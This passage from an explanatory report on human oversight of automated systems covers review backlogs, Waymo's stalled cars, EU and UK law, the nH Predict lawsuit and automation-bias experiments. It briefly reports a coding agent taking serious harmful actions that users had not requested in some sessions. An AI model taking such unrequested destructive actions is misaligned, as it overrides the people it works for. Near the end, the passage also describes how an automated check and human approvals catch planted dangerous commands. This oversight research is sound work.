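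| Reviews staff can do per day | Backlog after five days | Wait for a letter arriving then | Working days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 10 days | Never clears |
| 72 | 540 | 7.5 days | 45 |
| 90 | 450 | 5 days | 15 |
| 120 | 300 | 2.5 days | 5 |

A team with exactly enough staff for a normal day never recovers from one bad week, because it has no spare time to clear the backlog. Even with 20% spare capacity, the agency needs about two months to catch up.

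The agency could respond by referring fewer letters to a person. Delay adds to the cost of each review, and if it adds €20, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Referring less is reasonable when the surge comes from a larger number of ordinary letters, but dangerous when it comes from something unfamiliar, such as the new form, because the system's probabilities are then least reliable.

Another response is to start with the cases where review is worth the most. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) studies which of a language model's answers people should inspect when they can't inspect them all. In the agency's case, a review is worth (h − p) × C_e before subtracting the cost of the review. A postal address with p = 0.60 is more likely to be wrong than bank details with p = 0.85, but reviewing the address is worth €17.50 (0.35 × €50), while reviewing the bank details is worth €200 (0.10 ×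 €2,000).

The agency also has to decide what happens to an update while it waits. Keeping an old telephone number for a week does little harm, but keeping the old income figure for somebody who has just lost a job could leave them without money for food.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The staff give advice but do not drive the car. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars stood in traffic while they waited for answers.

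Waymo told the California regulator that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars by hand in the other cases, of which there were at least 63, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

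The phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

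Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for about every 43 cars, which may be plenty when cars need help at different times. If a tenth of the fleet needed help at once, each person would have about four requests to answer. A power cut causes this kind of surge because every car in the area has the same problem at once, and an average referral rate doesn't show that this can happen.

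Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and was now adapting them to its current scale. The cautious threshold had worked for a small fleet but produced too many requests as the fleet grew.

Waiting in traffic was also a poor safe state. Shortly after the power cut, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car has not reached an acceptable level of risk if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He suspected that poor handling of the queue of requests had contributed to the delays, a weakness he had seen across the industry. Some taxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to release particular cars first instead of treating each request separately.

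Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a company director told a city hearing in March (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also introduced a triage system for operational problems, given its hotline staff more training and promised a line that stays open during large events. At the hearing, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when capacity would increase.

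The instruction to the fleet lets the cars act alone, so they no longer send the requests. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote staff had stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark signal, which Waymo could check in its records of past requests. If staff almost always confirmed the car's choice, the requests added delay but little safety. But the instruction helps only in events that Waymo recognises as power cuts. In a flood or an earthquake, many cars could again send requests at once, and they would need somewhere safe to wait.

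## Who may override an output, and what must they be shown?

Human review protects nobody if the reviewer cannot change the output or tell when it is wrong. The EU's AI Act addresses both problems. Article 14 sets out what providers must make possible, and Article 26 sets out whom deployers must put in charge of oversight.

### The five abilities in Article 14

A provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that gives the people overseeing it five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table's abilities come from the European Commission's consolidated text, and the examples apply them to the benefits agency's claims system.

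| Ability | What it could mean for a caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the system misses one in five ineligible claims, and notices if it starts flagging everyone with two employers |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembers that more than half of all flags are wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 78 does not mean a 78% chance that the claim is ineligible |
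| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can pay a flagged claim |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Can reach the duty manager, who may pause the system |

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A caseworker could interpret a score perfectly and still not notice that the system had used last year's income. They also find the list uneven, because a stop button is a concrete requirement while "properly understand" is open to interpretation. The list names automation bias but omits exhaustion and poor motivation, which can do similar damage.

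Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. At the agency, competence could mean knowing benefit law well enough to decide a claim without the score. Training could include practice on claims that the system got wrong. A caseworker has authority if they may pay a flagged claim without someone else's approval. They have support if they have time to read the file and a manager who backs reasonable decisions that turn out badly.

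The Act doesn't say which employees may override an output, so the deployer has to decide, and it can set different rules for different overrides. The agency might let any caseworker clear a flag, but require a second signature to refuse a claim that the system had passed, because a wrong refusal could leave someone without rent money.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

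Two reviewers can catch more false matches if they work separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the figure stays at 10%. In practice, the figure will be between 1% and 10% even when reviewers work separately, because a close resemblance can fool both.

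EU or national law can lift the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it treats the rule as disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the second check for some of the people who need it most.

### Disregard, override and reverse

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and another for moving to a safe state. The clause titles appear in the contents list of CEN's draft, which the German standards body DIN published in August 2026. The list doesn't define the terms, but their ordinary meanings lead to different requirements.

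| Function | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disregard (set the output aside) | A way to decide the claim without the system |
| Override (replace the output) | Permission to change the result, and payment software that acts on the change |
| Reverse (undo its effects) | A record of what happened, and an effect that people can still undo |

A system may support one of these and not the others. If the payment software holds every flagged claim for 30 days, a caseworker can disregard the flag, but the claimant will still go without money for a month.

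The draft also has clauses under risk management on "reaction timeframe" and "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The underlying problem is that a person can prevent a harm only if they can notice it, understand it and act before it occurs. If caseworkers usually open a flag within four hours and need 30 minutes to decide, they can prevent a stopped payment that takes effect overnight, but not one that takes effect at once.

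An organisation can then delay the effect, have ordinary software block the most dangerous actions, or accept that people will see the output only afterwards. The draft lists retrospective review as one category of oversight, alongside continuous monitoring and intervention after an alert. Retrospective review may protect later claimants, but it helps the current one only if the agency can reverse the effect.

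For biometric identification, the contents list includes technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. It is safer to have software withhold a match until two people have confirmed it than to rely on an instruction to wait for them.

### When does human involvement count in data protection law?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee approve every output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant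 data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant's ability to repay, and a lender then refused the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. A signature from the lender's staff therefore doesn't settle whether the decision was automated, although the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

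If the agency's caseworkers refused 850 of the 900 claims flagged each month, although only 400 were ineligible, the system would in effect be deciding those claims. A high rate of agreement alone doesn't prove this, because careful caseworkers would also agree with a system that was nearly always right.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view on practical grounds, without offering a legal interpretation. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) says that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and that the deployer should presume the system is deciding where staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that Durham police adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation,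 but frequently followed the rating.

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers may do so in regulations.

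In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is allowed only if one of the exceptions applies. The UK now generally allows such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to human intervention.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

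An overseer needs more than legal authority. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How a caseworker could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change the system or its effects | Clears a flag, but the software holds the payment anyway |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it | Sees the score but not the claimant's file |
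| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it through | Is too exhausted to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests suitable weight | Earns a bonus for every refusal |

Sterz and colleagues argue that people who have power, knowledge and self-control are morally responsible for what happens. An agency therefore can't fairly blame a caseworker for a wrong refusal if the software gave them no way to prevent it. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work, a "pseudo-option".

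In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's External Advisory Group also had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to EDPS.

Article 14 mostly concerns power and knowledge and barely addresses intentions. Yet an organisation can easily give its reviewers bad reasons to agree with a system. A recruiter who must both prevent unfair rejections and invite only the strongest candidates may find that the two tasks conflict. Sterz and colleagues also warn that accountability can backfire. Staff who have to write a report only when they override may let a wrong output stand. The agency could reduce this effect by asking for a short reason whichever way the caseworker decides.

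The main weakness of the four conditions is that they are hard to test. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. But if a caseworker reads the whole file and still misses most errors, we could say either that oversight met the conditions and failed, or that the caseworker's knowledge was insufficient. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for proving that it works, which requires measuring what share of errors people catch.

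### The nH Predict litigation

A lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth depends on whether staff were free to depart from predictions made by a tool called nH Predict. Many older patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay there, based on similar past patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health programme mainly for older people.

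Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an article in a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate sued in November 2023, and other patients and families are also plaintiffs.

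The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had practically no room to disagree. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could extend one stay only by shortening others.

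#### The insurer's reply

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides coverage. According to its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these physicians can deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

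The four conditions show where the two accounts differ.

| Condition | If the alleged targets existed | On the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Staff could approve a longer stay, but only at a risk to their jobs | Coordinators can approve care, and physicians can approve or deny it |
| Epistemic access | Staff might know that a patient needed more care and still not act on it | Physicians review each patient's clinical information |
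| Self-control | Fear of dismissal could prevent staff from following their own judgement | Coordinators use clinical judgement to schedule reviews |
| Fitting intentions | Staff would have a reason to match the prediction instead of the patient's needs | Physicians apply Medicare's criteria |

Even by the company's account, nH Predict can influence which cases a physician judges, however independent that physician is. Coordinators use the software to help set the date on which they review a patient and either authorise a longer stay or refer the case to a physician. A short prediction could therefore bring a patient before a physician sooner.

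#### Two disputed figures

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit. Potter explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can infer little from the 18 reversals about the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed.

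The court cites a US Senate report that found the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is better evidence of a change, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with the software, so the increase doesn't show which of them caused it.

#### Where the case stands

In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that remain are contract claims about whether the insurer kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

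In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether nH Predict makes those decisions (*Order*, 2026). But it required the company to produce documents on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, and on its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the software. The staff records could show whether employees had reason to fear departing from a prediction.

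*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, opposes the company's late attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

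### What a reviewer needs to see

A caseworker with full authority can still make poor decisions if the screen shows only a score. The table compares two ways of giving a caseworker the same information.

| Information | Less useful | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying evidence | "Income mismatch" | The payslip and the declared income side by side, with their dates |
| Known weak spots | "AI can make mistakes" | "The agency has not tested this system on claimants with several employers" |
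| Uncertainty | "Score: 78" | "About 40 in 100 past claims with similar scores were ineligible" |
| Time available | "Urgent" | "Payment is due on Thursday at noon. Without a decision, the claim stays on hold." |
| Effect of an override | "Override" | "This clears the flag and releases €640 today" |

The evidence matters most, because it lets the caseworker reach a conclusion independently of the system. The EDPS also recommends showing confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. The scores help only if they are calibrated.

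Reviewers also need to know what consequences they could face for an override. EDPS notes that operators may leave an output they believe is wrong in place because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. A manager can help by judging an override on the evidence available at the time.

In its non-binding guide, the Spanish agency AESIA (2025) uses the example of a system that grants public aid. Officials should receive plain-language information on whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurate its predictions are, whether it treats similar families alike, and how it reached each decision. A caseworker reviewing a single case mainly needs to know how the system reached that decision. AESIA also recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately makes mistakes to test whether its users trust it too much.

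Reviewers have limited time to use all this information. The 900 claims flagged each month come to 45 on each of 20 working days. At 30 minutes per claim, three caseworkers would each need 7.5 hours a day. One caseworker working the same hours would have ten minutes per claim, and a longer explanation on the screen might only leave less time for the file.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which four groups of specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the system was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They asked for a clearly defined task, insight into how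 the system graded, a chance to contribute meaningfully to the result, and contact with other reviewers. These findings are participants' preferences, so they don't show that such a design would catch more errors.

### Explanations and judging first

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice as they judged the tone of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

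Another approach is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the system's. Sterz and colleagues explain that this might help because a judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 participants to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by replacing an ingredient. Some saw the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an organisation that chose its interface by user satisfaction might pick one that leads people to accept more wrong suggestions.

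Making a judgment before seeing an AI's output can also lead people to reject good advice. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's answer were less likely to agree with the tool, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower overall.

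If judging first made caseworkers ten percentage points less likely to agree with any flag, they would clear another 50 of the 500 eligible claims flagged each month, but also another 40 of the 400 ineligible ones. If a missed claim costs nine times as much as a wrong flag, the agency would lose more than it gained (40 × 9 = 360, against 50). Judging first would help only if it reduced agreement with wrong flags much more than with right ones, which the agency could test on past claims.

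### Overseers with no real choice

Another way to prevent mistakes is to remove the reviewer's bad options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who monitored videos of a delivery drone. In each of ten flights, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine flights, the available actions always included the right one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

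Participants with one available action made significantly better decisions than the other groups, and made them faster. They also felt less knowledgeable, less responsible for the crash and less as if they had caused it. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt, so narrowing the options improved performance only when it left a single action.

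Few people used the option to reject everything. The counts for the four groups add up to 50 out of about 2,800 decisions, although the paper's discussion gives 44; both are less than 2%. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting was a pseudo-choice, since doing nothing could not save the drone.

The study doesn't show whether people with restricted options would notice a bad recommendation in time to prevent harm, because the AI made no mistakes in the first nine flights and nobody could prevent the crash in the tenth. The participants also weren't drone specialists, and their decisions had no real consequences.

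In other settings, restricting a person's options can work better. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that offer a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Restricting the choice this way has improved accuracy on some tasks.

If the software leaves only one action, the person who presses the button adds no judgement but may still take the blame. It would be more honest to automate the action and let people work where they can change the result, for example by deciding in what weather the drone may fly. A useless second option would not solve the problem. People who had two options in the experiment felt about as responsible as those with six, so a designer could restore the feeling of responsibility without giving the overseer any real power, for example with a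 claims screen that offers only "refuse" and "refuse with a comment".

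## Do people catch the errors they are asked to catch?

A reviewer with authority, information and time can still let wrong outputs through. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have taken. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often people reject wrong outputs and how often they accept right ones. A caseworker who cleared every flag in the claims system would correct all 500 wrong flags in a typical month, but would also clear 400 ineligible claims.

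Testing whether people catch AI errors also requires knowing how they perform without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) gave doctors some wrong suggestions during simulated consultations. The doctors' diagnoses matched a wrong suggestion 56.9% of the time when they saw it and 40.4% of the time when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the errors that looked like automation bias would have happened anyway.

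### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. They first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and also played a lending game, in which a loan of 100 units grew to 300 and the applicant chose how much to return.

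Then 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. HR professionals tried to hire the person who had solved more sums, and bankers tried to lend to the person who had returned more money. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on the result of one applicant they had chosen.

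About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received it from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

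Even when the system's grades strongly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment, applicant chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Loan repayment, applicant recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
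| Sums solved, applicant chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved, applicant recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants did about as well as if they had chosen at random, and would have earned more by following either system. The table probably overstates the benefit of following the systems, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 applicants and did not test them on new ones.

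#### Effects by gender and nationality

Participants tended to favour women when they decided without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one, according to the team's shorter paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The full report finds this reversal among male participants and a weaker effect among women.

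The generic system also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. German participants did have such a bias, and the fair system did not reduce it.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low rate of following advice as algorithm aversion and say they observed no automation bias. But the discriminatory advice did change who was chosen, so people can ignore most of a system's useful advice and still pass on some of its bias. A small influence on each decision can add up. If advice that always favoured men lowered the share of women chosen from 50% to 45% across 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, 50 fewer women would get the job or loan.

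The participants had little chance of outperforming the system because they saw only the information it had used. A recruiter who had interviewed the applicants might have had better reasons to disagree. In later interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### When the candidates are equally good

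In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed biased recommendations much more closely. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform and got usable data from 528. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one racial group by choosing both of its candidates.

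The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose both white candidates and only one of the other two qualified candidates. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them control the bias.

| Simulated recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Usually white candidates | 75% | 70% |
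| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the recommendations did. They resisted total bias somewhat, but still followed it in 85% to 91% of choices.

The result probably differs from that of the Commission's experiment partly because of the candidates. Applicants in that experiment differed in education, income and other ways, so participants could choose according to their own preferences. Here, the four qualified men were about equally good, so the recommendation could serve as a tiebreaker. Participants could follow it without hiring a worse candidate, so the 90% figure does not show how often people would hire a worse one on a system's advice. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience.

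A participant could hardly have recognised the bias from one list. If an unbiased system picked two of the four qualified men at random, both would belong to the same racial group a third of the time. Ten lists that recommended only white candidates would be strong evidence of bias, but each participant completed only four tasks, one of them without any advice. A recruiter who handles a few vacancies a year has the same problem, so someone has to examine the totals across many lists, as the systemic layer of oversight requires.

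### Approving commands in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it needs the user's permission before it acts. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check blocks commands that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this check with human review.

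Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following counts.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
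|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 5% of the commands that the check had missed, compared with 15% of those it had blocked. The same commands seem to have been hard for both people and software to detect, so an organisation should not assume that two layers of checking fail independently.

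Testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is a likely reason. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

#### Single requests and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of single permission requests. This figure alone does not show careless review, because most commands are probably safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they consider plans more carefully. This figure does not measure how many errors they catch, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

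#### Limits of the comparison

The testers worked in a test environment where a destructive command could not damage their own projects, and developers may take more care with code they need. Anthropic published the study in support of its own product change, and users who see fewer requests can let the agent work for longer. Anthropic does not say how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment, which matters because software that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

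Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own settings and may have used the two settings for different work. The sample included only flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm.

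These limits are unlikely to reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands, because the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large. People still have a role. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure errors more directly, because researchers know the right diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI assessed six fictitious patients, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted it, according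 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors exposed to the errors scored significantly lower, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the tool.

A larger trial, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), tested whether it helps to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. It randomly assigned 259 clinicians to an AI system that always showed its predictions or to one that withheld the inaccurate ones.

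| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI predictions | 62% | 47% to 75% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 36% to 65% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 40% to 69% |

Withholding predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it also led clinicians to miss more cases that needed treatment. They may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that no treatment was needed. A system that refers a case to a person should therefore display a notice that it has made no prediction.

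Experience helps people catch errors, but not enough. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
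| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to classify the mammogram correctly, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment does not show how the readers would have classified the same 12 images without a suggestion. A hospital that relied on its staff to correct a faulty system would still have reason to worry.

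### Cases in which people do override

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who receive reports of child abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. A software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

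The study has an advantage over most experiments because the decisions it examined affected real families and the errors arose by accident. But it covers only one agency and does not show that staff noticed every wrong score.

Newer medical studies also find that people resist many errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong, and doctors who were wrong switched 64.3% of the time when the model was right.

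Some specialists rely on AI much less. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and relied on it more when it was correct. In the paper's own experiment, the participants, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The dermatologists were judging images in their own speciality, which may explain part of the difference.

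*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses (2.3%), and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of those (78%). This apparent failure rate needs to be compared with the pathologists' unaided work, because they might have made some of the same errors without AI.

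But in 81 of the 93 wrong diagnoses, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The pathologist had changed from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been right without AI (120 − 81), so pathologists abandoned at least 31% of those right answers, close to the 35% among the 46 doctors. Across the whole trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI and 32 from right to wrong, so the assistance did far more good than harm even though pathologists seldom corrected the AI's mistakes.

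### Do people and AI do better together?

People reviewing an AI system's output can be more accurate than people working alone and still less accurate than the system alone. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI system 90%, and the two together 87%. Letting the doctor use the system raises the doctor's accuracy by seven points, but because the doctor can overrule the system, the result is three points less accurate than the system alone.

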